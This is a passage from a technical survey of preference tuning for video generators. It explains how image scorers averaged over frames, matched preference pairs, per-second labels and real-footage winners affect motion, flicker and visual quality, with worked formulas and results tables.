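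A reward with no obvious connection to motion can also change it. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) tuned the small Wan 2.1 toward an anime style. Subject consistency and aesthetic quality fell slightly, but dynamic degree rose, perhaps because the model associates anime with livelier scenes.

Many generators produce still clips before any preference tuning. *CoRe* (2026), which deals with a related collapse under a fixed reward on latents, shows a pretrained model that draws the requested horse but leaves its head motionless. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also describes a general tendency of text-to-video models toward static, image-like clips.

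Image-to-video generators also produce still clips for another reason. Choi and colleagues compared the text and image versions of Wan 2.1 and traced the difference in motion to fine detail in the input image. In the image version, that detail appeared after a single denoising step, before any large movement had formed. Blurring the input image raised dynamic degree, and stronger blur raised it further, but the clips lost sharpness. Blurring the image only in the early steps avoided most of that loss and raised dynamic degree by an average of 33 percent across several models. Since none of this changed the weights, the models could still produce more motion.

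The same cause may affect the embodied world models, which also start from a given frame. Li, Lin and colleagues evaluated them with eight visual metrics, including motion smoothness but not the amount of motion. Some of the nearly static clips they attribute to reward hacking could therefore be ones the models would have made before tuning.

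## Training runs against image rewards applied frame by frame

Many developers tune video generators with scorers built for single images. The training code scores some or all of a clip's frames separately and averages the results. This reward does not measure what changes between frames, and training on it has produced still clips in some runs and jittery ones in others. The number of frames scored seems to make a large difference.

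### Why developers use image scorers

People have rated far more images than videos. *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024) lists the training data for three popular image scorers. HPSv2 was trained on 798,090 human choices on 433,760 pairs of images, PickScore on 584,000 preferences, and an aesthetic predictor from the organization LAION on 176,000 ratings from 1 to 10. VideoReward's 182,000 labeled video pairs appeared only in 2025.

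Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had no suitable video reward model when they began tuning a video generator on human preferences in *InstructVideo*, and collecting enough ratings to train one would have been too expensive. They argued that preferences about images should carry over to videos because videos are natural extensions of images.

Image scorers also save memory in reward backpropagation, because they do not need the whole clip. Prabhudesai and colleagues decoded only a few random frames at each update, which helped them train on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card.

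### What an average over frames leaves out

For a clip with frames $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and prompt $y$, an image scorer $r$ gives the frame-level reward

$$R(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y)$$

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling or reversing the frames does not change $R$. Showing every frame twice in a row, which halves the speed, does not change it either.

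An average cannot exceed its largest term either:

$$R(x_1,\dots,x_T) \le \max_t\, r(x_t, y)$$

A clip that repeats the original's best frame throughout reaches this limit, so it always scores at least as high as the original. Likewise, if $x^*$ is the highest-scoring image for the prompt, no clip can score higher than one that shows $x^*$ in every frame.

Suppose four frames show a dancer crouching, taking off, in the air and landing, and an image scorer gives them 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.

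| Clip | Frame scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The leap | 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.65 |
| The leap backwards | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.65 |
| The frames in random order | 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.65 |
| The leap at half speed | 0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.65 |
| The crouch repeated | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 |
| The landing repeated | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 |
| The landing, with the costume flashing between two equally attractive colors | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 |

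The last two clips tie for first place, although one is frozen and the other flickers badly. A third clip could tie with them by showing a perfect leap in which every frame scores 0.8. The reward allows good movement but gives the generator no reason to prefer it. (Some researchers use shuffled or reversed clips as negative examples when they train video reward models, as a later section describes.)

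Li and colleagues make a related point about image-editing scorers. A video that repeats a clip's first frame gets that frame's score, which may be higher or lower than the clip's average. They present this as a structural limitation rather than a measured bias.

With an image scorer, a clip can change completely from frame to frame and still get the maximum score. Frame-level rewards therefore differ from consistency scores, which fall when the frames change.

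Single frames do contain traces of movement. A fast arm may be blurred, and a frame from the middle of a jump may catch an awkward pose. An image scorer that gives such frames lower scores indirectly favors clips with less motion. This would fit the weak negative correlation that Liao and colleagues found between motion and aesthetic score.

### Stillness and flicker

The gradient of the reward shows how training could lead to either fault. For frame $t$ it is

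$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_t} = \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{\partial r(x_t, y)}{\partial x_t}$$

An image reward applied frame by frame pushes each frame toward a higher-scoring picture without regard to its neighbors. If one kind of picture scores much higher than the rest, such as a sharp image of a dancer in a balanced pose, all the frames move toward it and the clip becomes still. If many different pictures score about equally well, neighboring frames can move toward different ones, so textures or colors change from frame to frame.

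The generator itself keeps the frames coherent, because it produces them jointly and learned in pretraining to make neighboring frames similar. Prabhudesai and colleagues recognized that an image reward could make the frames identical or incoherent. They report that neither happened in their runs and suggest that pretraining had constrained the generator enough to prevent it.

VADER sends the gradient only through the last denoising step, as in the editing runs described earlier. It raised the average score on the aesthetic predictor from 4.61 to 7.31 on training prompts and from 4.49 to 7.12 on new ones, while DPO and an older reinforcement-learning method reached at most 4.71. In 100 comparisons with the generator ModelScope, people rated the version tuned on HPSv2 as higher quality 79 percent of the time.

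These results show large gains in appearance, but they include no measurements of motion or flicker. The only evidence that the clips didn't lose motion or flicker is what the researchers noticed in them. Wu and colleagues later found that DPO can lower dynamic degree while every other score rises, which suggests that a moderate loss of motion would be easy to miss.

For one task, Prabhudesai and colleagues replaced the image scorer with V-JEPA, a video model trained to predict hidden parts of a clip from the visible ones. The task was to extend clips from Stable Video Diffusion, an image-to-video generator, to three times their usual length by feeding the last frame back in as the next input. Errors accumulated, and a teddy bear lost its shape. V-JEPA's prediction error is low when the parts of a clip fit together, so they used the negative of that error as the reward. The example clips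 were more coherent after training.

Unlike an image scorer, V-JEPA processes the frames together, so its reward can reflect their order. But a frozen clip is very easy to predict, so this reward may not preserve motion.

### Scoring fewer frames

Yuan and colleagues ran into trouble with image rewards when they tuned ModelScope's text-to-video generator, which makes 16-frame clips, by backpropagation from HPSv2. For each training example, they added noise to a real video of an animal, had the generator denoise it and scored the result. They used only part of the noise range, so the resulting clip kept some of the real video's broad structure.

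Their first runs scored the frames densely, and the motion became less continuous. They then divided each clip into four segments of four frames and scored one random frame from each. With a plain average of the four scores, they still noticed body structures twitching and colors jittering. Their final version gives more weight to frames near the middle:

$$R = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} e^{-\lambda\,|g(i) - F/2|}\; r(x_{g(i)}, y)$$

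Here $F=16$ is the number of frames, $S=4$ is the number of segments, and $g(i)$ is the position of the frame drawn from segment $i$, counting from 0. The constant $\lambda$, set to 1, controls how fast the weight falls off.

The weight falls steeply from 1 at frame 8 to 0.37 at frames 7 and 9 and 0.0003 at frame 0. Averaged over the random draws, about 80 percent of the weight lies on frames 7 to 9, so the reward applies mainly to one moment in the middle of the clip.

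The weighting makes the score depend on each frame's position, so shuffling the frames can now change it. The score still does not compare one frame with another, and a clip that repeats the best possible picture still gets the highest score. The weighting probably helps by training the outer frames only weakly for picture quality, so they can keep the movement learned in pretraining.

The weighting may also help by making the reward weaker overall, since the average total weight is only about a seventh of what a plain average would give. An optimizer that rescales its gradients would cancel much of this difference. With $\lambda=0.5$, which spreads the weight more evenly and increases the total, the reward dropped sharply during training, then rose again while the clips got worse.

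Yuan and colleagues judged the effect on motion by eye from a clip of a white dog walking. In their user study, two people compared clips for 100 prompts and preferred the quality of the tuned model's clips in 75.5 percent of cases and the original model's in 9.0 percent. The raters judged overall quality and fit to the prompt, so the study has no separate result for motion.

In *Reward-Forcing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned Wan 2.1 into a fast generator that makes a clip in chunks, each continuing from the previous ones. They first trained it to imitate 1,400 sampling runs by the original model, which taught it consistent movement but little texture. They then added texture by backpropagating from ImageReward, another image scorer based on human preferences.

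Zhang and colleagues applied ImageReward only to the last frame. When they scored randomly chosen frames instead, the motion degree was more than 10 percentage points lower. They attribute the loss to ImageReward, which focuses on texture and does not measure continuity. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the version that kept more motion also used ImageReward.

The difference must come from which frames the reward scores. If only the last frame is scored, a video of a dancer who leaps and lands in a beautiful pose gets the same reward as one of a dancer who holds that pose throughout. But if any frame might be scored, the video of the leap loses points for every less attractive frame before the landing.

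### HPSv3 and the best 30 percent of frames

The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) gives the clearest account of an image reward leading to static video. It describes a 13.6-billion-parameter generator that the Chinese company Meituan tuned with GRPO, using HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, to judge visual quality. When HPSv3 was the only reward, the generator tended to produce static clips. The report includes example frames but does not quantify the loss of motion.

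The stillness arose without reward gradients, probably because the calmest clips in each group had the highest-scoring frames.

The final version splits HPSv3 into two scores:

- HPSv3-general uses the fixed prompt "A high-quality image" for every frame and averages over the whole clip, so it covers only visual quality.
- HPSv3-percentile uses the clip's own caption and averages only the top 30 percent of frame scores, so it also covers fit to the prompt.

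The second score addresses a problem with captions that describe change. Suppose the caption says a dancer walks onto a stage and leaps. In a ten-frame clip, three frames show the leap and score 0.9, while seven show her walking and score 0.5 because they match only part of the caption. A frozen clip of her in midair scores 0.9 on every frame.

| Clip | Average of all frames | Average of the top 30 percent |
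|---|---|---|
| She walks, then leaps | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| She hangs frozen in the air | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A plain average penalizes the dancer for walking first, even though the caption asks for it. The percentile score removes this penalty because a few frames that match the caption well are enough for a high score. But it does not reward the change, so the frozen clip ties with the correct one. HPSv3-general still averages over every frame and may lower its score for blurred or awkward frames.

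When computing advantages, LongCat-Video also divides by the largest standard deviation among the groups in a batch. Ordinary GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation, which can turn small score differences into large advantages when the clips for one prompt all score about the same. With the larger divisor, those differences have little influence, so a slight preference for stillness in such a group does less harm.

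The team also added a motion reward, which it credits with counteracting the stillness, so the percentile score's contribution is unclear. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* adopted both HPSv3 scores at a low weight, again alongside motion rewards. Comparing a run that uses the plain average with one that uses the percentile score, both without a motion reward, would show whether the percentile score helps.

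### Runs that kept their motion

Image rewards have not always lowered ratings of motion quality. *TAGRPO* (2026) tuned an image-to-video version of Wan 2.2 on HPSv3, and people's ratings of dynamic quality rose slightly, from 3.28 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Raters were told to judge how natural, fluid and realistic the motion was, not how much of it there was. A calmer clip with fewer distortions could get a higher rating, so this result does not contradict LongCat-Video's.

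*Golden Anchor for Video Generation* (2026) tested its method with image-based supervision on four image-to-video models and reports changes in dynamic degree ranging from −4.20 percent on LTX-Video to +32.35 percent on Kling v3 Pro. Imaging quality rose on all four, so better frames do not have to come with less motion. Supervision from VideoReward still produced a higher dynamic degree than image supervision on every model.

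Image rewards can also fail in other ways. When *Diffusion-DRF* used PickScore as its training reward, the generator's overall benchmark score fell early, to far below the untuned model's. In a separate test that trained on one prompt at a time, 100 steps with either PickScore or VideoReward led to obvious style changes or visible distortions.

*AutoRefiner* (2025) likewise reports reward hacking after fine-tuning with small added weight matrices. The rewards were HPSv2.1, CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches the prompt, and a video scorer. The paper's own method trains a network to adjust the noise during sampling, and the paper reports no such hacking with it.

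### Rewards that compare frames with an input image

In image-to-video generation, the clip has to stay faithful to its input image, which ordinary image scorers don't measure. Aoshima, Shinohara and Park (2025), in *Video Consistency Distance*, tried HPS, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor in preliminary runs and found that the frames became drastically different from the input. A frame-level reward allows this drift because a later frame can score higher by adopting a style that the scorer rates highly.

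Their alternative compares a randomly chosen frame $x_i$ with the input image, which is also the first frame $x_1$:

$$\mathrm{VCD}(x_1, x_i) = \frac{N-i+1}{N}\Big[W(A_1, A_i) + W(P_1, P_i)\Big]$$

The image network VGG19 turns each picture into features, and a Fourier transform splits these into amplitudes $A$ and phases $P$. Roughly, amplitudes capture overall properties such as color and lighting, while phases capture local shapes and edges. Training minimizes the Wasserstein distance $W$, which measures how much the values in one collection would have to change to match those in the other. It doesn't depend on where each value occurs, so moving the dancer to the left should increase it less than changing her costume would.

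The weight on each frame's distance from the input shrinks over the clip. In a 25-frame clip it is 0.96 for the second frame and 0.04 for the last, which leaves later frames freer to differ. But the distance reaches its minimum, zero, when a frame is identical to the input, so a still clip gets the highest possible reward whatever the weights.

Aoshima and colleagues tuned two generators by reward backpropagation and compared their reward with V-JEPA.

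| Generator and VBench measure | Before tuning | V-JEPA | Video Consistency Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora, dynamic degree | 26.59 | 29.92 | 17.56 |
| Open-Sora, camera motion | 33.79 | 35.36 | 24.64 |
| Open-Sora, subject consistency | 96.27 | 93.83 | 97.94 |
| Open-Sora, temporal flickering | 98.98 | 98.48 | 99.21 |
| Wan 2.1, dynamic degree | 43.82 | 44.47 | 39.27 |
| Wan 2.1, camera motion | 22.28 | 22.18 | 20.31 |
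| Wan 2.1, subject consistency | 96.40 | 96.39 | 97.12 |
| Wan 2.1, temporal flickering | 97.90 | 97.88 | 98.18 |

Open-Sora produced a third fewer dynamic clips, a drop well beyond the uncertainty in the figures. Wan 2.1's drop was much smaller and only slightly more than chance would explain. The camera-motion score, which measures whether the camera follows the prompt, also fell. Aoshima and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the reward keeps the clip too close to its first frame.

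V-JEPA made Open-Sora's clips less consistent by VBench's measures, even though Prabhudesai and colleagues had introduced it to improve consistency. It did not reduce motion, and the increase in motion on Open-Sora was within the margin of error.

When Aoshima and colleagues replaced the Wasserstein distance in the reward with a plain position-by-position difference, Open-Sora's dynamic degree fell to 0.00. A position-by-position comparison counts every displacement as an error, so the generator learned to produce videos without motion. When they kept the Wasserstein distance but dropped the Fourier transform, the dynamic degree was 2.11.

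The evidence for the shrinking weight is less convincing. Aoshima and colleagues introduced it to prevent still clips, yet the version without it got a slightly higher dynamic-degree score from VideoScore (2.78 against 2.69), along with lower quality and consistency scores. The weight seems to have helped maintain quality and consistency, but this test does not show that it preserved motion.

Fifteen people also compared the clips. On images from VBench, they found Open-Sora's clips more consistent after tuning in 22 percent of comparisons and less consistent in 6 percent. They judged the motion equally natural in 86 percent. The question was about naturalness, so their answers don't show whether they noticed that there was less movement.

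### Rewards for keeping a face the same

A person's face often changes over a generated clip, especially when it is small and the person moves a lot. In *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2026), Shen, Jiang and colleagues used ArcFace, a face-recognition network, as a reward. They point out that the obvious version of this reward, which compares each generated face with the one in the input image, encourages the generator to copy the original expression into every frame.

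They therefore compare each generated frame $\hat{x}_i$ with all $F$ faces from a real video of the same person:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F} \cos\big(\phi(\hat{x}_i), \phi(x_j)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the feature vector ArcFace computes for a face. The reward is the average of $s_i$ over the generated frames. The faces in the pool vary in angle and expression, so copying the input image is no longer the obvious way to score well.

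The pool changes less than it first appears to. If we scale every feature list to unit length, the average of the cosines equals the product of $\phi(\hat{x}_i)$ with a single vector, the mean of the pool:

$$s_i = \phi(\hat{x}_i)\cdot m, \qquad m = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F}\phi(x_j)$$

Each generated face is compared with one face averaged from the pool. This average depends less on the expression in the input, so copying the input gets a lower reward. Changing expression still brings no extra reward, because a clip that holds the best-matching face throughout would score highest.

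Shen and colleagues also used a KL penalty and tested what happened without each safeguard. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, to look for clips in which the face had become stiff and unresponsive to the prompt.

| Version of Wan 2.2 | Face similarity | Clips with stiff faces |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.578 | 7% |
| Tuned without the KL penalty | 0.754 | 58% |
| Tuned without the face pool | 0.739 | 52% |
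| Tuned with both | 0.694 | 10% |

The versions with the highest face similarity had by far the most stiff faces, so choosing by reward alone would have selected the worst one.

Overall motion hardly changed with both safeguards in place. Dynamic degree fell from 19.45 to 19.17 on the larger Wan 2.2 model, from 27.79 to 27.26 on the smaller one, and from 8.93 to 8.31 on the team's own model. In a user study with 96 volunteers, the amount of motion was also about the same before and after tuning.

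The training setup probably helped keep the change small. Training lasted only 100 steps and sent the gradient through the last four denoising steps. The larger Wan 2.2 uses separate networks for high and low noise, and Shen and colleagues updated only the low-noise one. This left the network that determines broad movement unchanged, but that cannot explain the equally small change in the other two models.

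Dynamic degree is also a poor test for this kind of hacking because it depends on the largest movements in the picture. The faces in the training videos were at most 100 by 100 pixels, around one percent of the picture, so a clip of a person walking across the scene with a rigid face would still count as dynamic.

### Hardly anyone has measured flicker

The argument about averages predicts flicker as well as stillness, but few studies of frame-level tuning have tested for flicker. Yuan et al. and Prabhudesai et al. judged it only by eye.

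VBench's temporal-flickering score is available for the two reference-based rewards, and it improved with both. With Video Consistency Distance, Open-Sora's score rose from 98.98 to 99.21, which means the average pixel change between frames fell from about 2.6 to 2.0 on the 255-point scale. With the face reward, the scores of all three generators rose by less than 0.2 points.

These gains may reflect less movement rather than less flicker, since movement also changes pixels and dynamic degree fell in all of these runs. Both rewards pull every frame toward one reference, which should itself suppress flicker. The runs are therefore weak evidence about scorers such as HPSv2 or PickScore, which use no reference.

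The closest result to a measured increase comes from another variant that Aoshima and colleagues tested. When they trained Open-Sora on amplitudes alone, its flickering score fell from 98.98 to 97.76, which means the average pixel change more than doubled, from 2.6 to 5.7. Consistency with the input image improved at the same time. Both changes would be expected if the reward fixed the overall colors and lighting but left fine detail free to vary between frames. However, more movement could also lower the flickering score, and the published comparison gives no dynamic degree for this variant.

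To separate changes in flicker from loss of movement, researchers could tune a generator on a plain image scorer and measure flicker only on prompts for static scenes, as in VBench's original design. They could then measure dynamic degree on other prompts to see whether the same training had also reduced movement.

Work on video compression has shown this mechanism in at least one related setting. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026) trained a network to reconstruct videos with a loss computed on each frame independently. Some regions looked plausible in every frame but were unstable between frames, and the loss provided no gradient to correct them. The paper proposes an extra term that matches the differences between neighboring frames to those in the source video. Preference tuning for text-to-video usually has no source video to match, so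 a reward that penalizes flicker would have to distinguish movement from errors using only the generated clip.

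## Changing the preference pairs: matched motion, segment labels and reweighting

Ordinary preference pairs often reward stillness along with cleanness. Several groups have tried to prevent this by changing the pairs, or each clip's weight in the loss, while keeping DPO. The most direct way is to match the motion of the two clips in each pair, so that motion has little effect on which one is preferred.

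### Two clips from one real video

Wu and colleagues call their version of this idea StructuralDPO. It starts from a real video $x$, such as a recording of a dancer leaping across a stage, and uses the video's caption as the prompt. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a guidance level $\eta$ at random between 0.65 and 0.8.
2. Draw two independent arrays of noise, $\epsilon^0$ and $\epsilon^1$, and mix each with the latent of the real video:

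$$x_n^0 = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^0, \qquad x_n^1 = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^1$$

3. Let the generator denoise both mixtures, starting at step $n = \mathrm{round}(\eta N)$ of its $N$ sampling steps and counting down to 1.
4. Ask annotators which of the two finished clips is better.

With $\eta = 0.75$ and 40 sampling steps, each mixture is one quarter video and three quarters noise, and the sampler skips the first ten steps, which normally determine the broad movement. That movement comes from the real video instead, so the dancer leaps in both clips. The generator still fills in her face, fingers and costume, and makes different mistakes each time.

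A lower $\eta$ means more guidance from the real video. At $\eta = 1$ the procedure would be the ordinary one, and at $\eta = 0$ both clips would be the real video. Slow scenes came out clean with little guidance, while demanding movement needed more. Guidance therefore also makes the generator's task easier, so the pairs include more clips with both strong motion and few flaws. Such clips are rare in independent pairs.

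Both clips in a pair need the same guidance level. In a trial with unequal levels, the clip with more guidance usually won, and the DPO loss soon became low, but the generator's videos did not improve. Wu and colleagues suspect that the generator learned to recognize statistical traces of the guidance level rather than the qualities people preferred.

The main comparison used the same 30,000 prompts as the ordinary DPO run and again produced about 10,000 pairs with a winner. The table shows the results on MotionBench, including those for DenseDPO, which adds labels for each second of video. The dynamics score and the last four measures, except imaging quality, come from VisionReward.

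| Measure | Before tuning | Ordinary DPO | StructuralDPO | DenseDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree | 83.69 | 72.55 | 79.95 | 84.73 |
| Dynamics | 0.840 | 0.709 | 0.839 | 0.858 |
| Imaging quality | 56.26 | 61.20 | 59.84 | 61.52 |
| Text alignment | 0.261 | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.359 |
| Visual quality | 0.112 | 0.172 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| Temporal consistency | 0.154 | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.232 |

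StructuralDPO lost 3.7 points of dynamic degree, about a third of the loss with ordinary DPO, and the dynamics score did not change. But visual quality improved by only 0.040, compared with 0.060 for ordinary DPO. In a user study on the VideoJAM-bench prompts, participants also saw more motion in StructuralDPO's clips but rated them lower on the other aspects.

The method needs real videos with good motion. Wu and colleagues filtered theirs for motion strength and demanding action. A collection of slow clips would yield pairs in which both videos are slow. Matching also doesn't train the generator to produce more motion than it already does, so it can prevent a loss of motion but does little to fix a generator whose videos were too still to begin with.

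### Why matched pairs can damage what was right

Wu and colleagues attribute the lower quality partly to the reduced variety of the pairs. They also argue that matched pairs can make a generator unlearn things it already does well.

Suppose the two clips in a preference pair show the same stage, curtain and leap, and differ only in the dancer's left arm. The Flow-DPO loss lowers the generator's error on the whole winning clip and raises it on the whole losing clip. These two effects largely oppose each other in the regions the clips share. If the losing clip's effect is stronger, the generator gets worse at producing the stage, even though it was correct in both clips.

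The push from the losing clip may well be stronger, because a flaw in one place can disturb the network's predictions elsewhere. Wu and colleagues tested this with Flux, an open image generator. They encoded 5,195 real images as latents and blurred a central patch covering 6.25 percent of each, at four strengths. They added the same noise to the intact and blurred versions and measured the generator's error outside the patch. The error was higher for the blurred version, even though the two versions were identical outside the patch, and the gap grew as the blur got stronger.

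This confirms one step of the argument. The test did not train the generator, however, and a larger error does not by itself prove that an update does harm. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*, give a more exact condition. Let $g_w$ be the gradient that would make the winning clip more likely, and $g_l$ the one that would make the losing clip more likely. A DPO update moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$, so the log-likelihood of the winning clip changes roughly in proportion to

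$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

Suppose $g_w$ and $g_l$ have lengths 1 and 1.2. If the clips are so alike that the cosine between the gradients is 0.95, the result is $1 - 1.14 = -0.14$, and the update makes the winning clip less likely. If the clips have little in common and the cosine is 0.3, the result is $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$, and the update makes the winning clip more likely.

Liu, Kong and colleagues also observed the effect in training. Late in the run, their generator's error on winning clips rose well above that of the frozen reference model. When they added a penalty for this, the error stayed close to or below the reference model's.

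Similarity between the clips cannot be the only cause, though. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) paired real videos with clips generated from one of their frames, so the two clips in each pair were much less alike than those in a StructuralDPO pair. Plain DPO still raised the error on both winners and losers, until the videos developed grid-like blurring. This can happen because the DPO loss falls as long as the error on the losing clip grows faster. It therefore remains unclear how much of StructuralDPO's lower quality comes from shared regions and how much from less varied pairs.

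One remedy is to leave shared regions out of the loss. *InpaintDPO* (2025) does this for pairs of images that contain the same given foreground, applying the preference loss only to the background. Without a training signal for the foreground, the model gradually preserved it less well, so the method adds a second term to preserve the foreground. Researchers can also create pairs that differ only in certain regions. An earlier method, LocalDPO, as described in *GenLPO* (2026), regenerates randomly chosen regions of real videos. *GenLPO*, which tunes generators of driving videos, instead chooses regions where generated scenes contain mismatched objects or inconsistent geometry.

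### A label for every second

DenseDPO keeps the matched pairs and changes the labels. Wu and colleagues divided each five-second clip into one-second segments and had labelers compare the clips segment by segment, with ties allowed. This works because the movement is aligned, so the dancer takes off at the same moment in both clips. With independent pairs, labelers might have to compare a takeoff with a landing.

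For each segment $f$, let $l_f$ be $+1$ if the first clip is better and $-1$ if the second is. Let $s_f^0$ and $s_f^1$ be the amounts by which the trained model's denoising error exceeds the reference model's on that segment of each clip. These are the same comparisons as $a$ and $b$ in the Flow-DPO loss, but for one second at a time. The DenseDPO loss adds them up before applying $\sigma$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\sum_{f} l_f\,\big(s_f^0 - s_f^1\big)\right)\right]$$

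Tied segments contribute nothing. The network still processes the whole clip, so it can use what happens before and after a segment.

Suppose the dancer's arm bends the wrong way in second 2 of the first clip, and her face flickers in second 4 of the second clip. The labels for the five seconds are then tie, $-1$, tie, $+1$, tie. Training moves the generator toward the second clip's arm and the first clip's face. With one label for the whole clip, annotators would either have called a tie, making the pair useless, or picked a winner and reinforced its flaw.

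Over 60 percent of the pairs had both winning and losing segments, and more than 80 percent had at least one segment with a winner. When labelers judged whole clips, only about a third of the pairs had a winner.

On MotionBench, DenseDPO's dynamic degree was 84.73, about the same as before tuning, and its quality scores were close to those of ordinary DPO or slightly better. On VideoJAM-bench, its dynamic degree was 85.38, compared with 84.16 before tuning and 80.25 after ordinary DPO. DenseDPO needed fewer generated videos because it used 10,000 labeled pairs instead of 30,000, but labeling each pair second by second took longer, so the annotators' total working time was similar.

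Wu and colleagues varied the labels to find out what caused the improvement. The table shows results on VideoJAM-bench.

| Labels | Dynamic degree | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DenseDPO | 85.38 | 0.376 |
| Twice as many | 85.55 | 0.395 |
| Half as many | 84.25 | 0.305 |
| 20 percent reversed | 84.85 | 0.368 |
| 40 percent reversed | 84.27 | 0.250 |
| Merged into one label per clip | 84.54 | 0.342 |

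Merging the labels of each clip by majority vote brought the results back to StructuralDPO's level. The gain therefore comes from training on the seconds separately, not from labelers judging short segments more carefully.

Dynamic degree, in the first column, hardly changes. Reversing 40 percent of the labels lowered the visual-quality score by a third but dynamic degree by only about one point. The matched pairs seem to protect motion almost regardless of the labels, which determine how much visual quality improves. Noisy labels also weaken training overall, which would protect motion too, but that can't explain why doubling the number of correct labels didn't reduce motion.

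Labeling each second separately still relies on flaws being brief. A labeler who sees one second at a time may not notice that a dancer lands before she jumps. Shorter segments locate flaws more precisely but take more work to label. In a test with 5,000 pairs, visual quality was 0.326 with half-second segments, 0.305 with one-second segments and 0.291 with two-second segments, but half-second labels took twice the work. DenseDPO also only partly avoids the unlearning problem, because when an arm bends badly, the correct stage behind it still enters the loss for that second.

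Liu, Kong and colleagues got much smaller gains from DenseDPO. They used it on another generator, Wan-VACE, with labels from a reward model. A score for how authentic the frames look rose only from 0.804 to 0.819, and motion smoothness rose from 0.974 to 0.975. This is weak evidence against the method because they changed the generator, the resolution and the source of the labels at once. It suggests that the results with human labels may not hold with labels from a reward model.

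### Automatic labels from GPT o3

Wu and colleagues had more success with automatic labels. They showed frames from two matched segments to OpenAI's GPT o3, a vision-language model with no special training for this task, and asked it which segment had fewer artifacts. They told it that the layout and motion were similar and that only the details mattered. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the clips, and counted contradictory answers as a tie. This raised accuracy by around 10 percent.

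| Labeler | Agreement with people on one-second segments | Agreement on five-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 71.9% | 59.7% |
| VisionReward | 72.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT o3, whole clip at once | 70.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT o3, majority of segments | 70.0% | 70.6% |

GPT o3 did little better than guessing when it judged whole clips. It was more accurate than the specialized reward models when it judged each second of video separately and the verdict was decided by majority vote.

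The next table shows VisionReward's scores on VideoJAM-bench after training on labels from each source.

| Labels and method | Dynamics | Visual quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.680 | 0.192 | 0.770 |
| VisionReward, StructuralDPO | 0.622 | 0.347 | 0.785 |
| GPT o3 on whole clips, StructuralDPO | 0.621 | 0.284 | 0.759 |
| GPT o3 on segments, DenseDPO | 0.672 | 0.368 | 0.842 |
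| Human labels, DenseDPO | 0.680 | 0.376 | 0.863 |

Training on GPT o3's segment labels worked nearly as well as training on human labels, but it used all 55,000 videos, 5.5 times as many as the run with human labels. GPT o3 also failed on complicated actions such as tennis strokes and cartwheels, partly because a one-second segment is too short to show them.

The two runs with automatic labels for whole clips lost some motion even though their pairs were matched. Human labels for whole clips had given a dynamics score of 0.652. Matching reduces the opportunity for bias, but small differences in movement must remain in the pairs, and a labeler that favors the calmer clip can still pass that preference on.

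### Real footage as the winner

Where real videos are available, researchers can also use them as the winning clips, which removes the need for labels. *RealDPO* (2025) does this for complex human movement, where reward models are unreliable. The method assumes that the real clip is always better, and that the generator will learn the differences viewers care about rather than incidental ones such as a particular camera's grain.

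Du and colleagues tested it on the 14-billion-parameter image-to-video version of Wan 2.1. They removed static scenes from their real videos, took a reference frame from each video, and had the generator make the losing clip from that frame. The table gives dynamic degree on two test sets of about 500 clips each, one of human activity and one of mixed subjects.

| Training | Human activity | Mixed subjects |
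|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 52.1 | 68.2 |
| SFT on the real clips | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| DPO with the real clips as winners | 56.8 | 68.2 |

The last two rows are the most important comparison because both runs used the same real videos. SFT reduced motion, with a drop well beyond sampling error on the mixed set, while DPO did not. In these runs, the generator therefore kept its motion only when the good examples were paired with its own failures. When a still generated clip loses to a real video with movement, stillness becomes one of the features that distinguish the loser, which reverses the bias in ordinary pairs.

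Du and colleagues also trained on hand-labeled pairs of generated clips. After tuning, dynamic degree on the human-activity set was 54.6, slightly higher than before. This seems to contradict the large loss that Wu and colleagues measured after ordinary DPO, possibly because both clips in an image-to-video pair start from the same picture, which makes them more alike. Wu and colleagues propose a shared starting image as an alternative to guidance from a real video, since it would leave more room for variation.

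In *RDPO*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a clip denoised from a partly noised real video as the winner and one generated from pure noise as the loser. This resembles Wu and colleagues' failed trial with unequal guidance. To keep the two clips closer together, Qian and colleagues make several noisy versions of the real video and choose the one nearest to the generator's own array at that step. They start with heavily noised videos, which teach broad movement, and later use less noise to teach details.

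Training LTX-Video on the pairs with DPO alone raised its score on Physics IQ, a test of physical realism, from 24.40 to 24.71. Alternating DPO with SFT raised it to 25.21. SFT alone reached 24.63, so the pairs by themselves added little. The published scores do not include dynamic degree.

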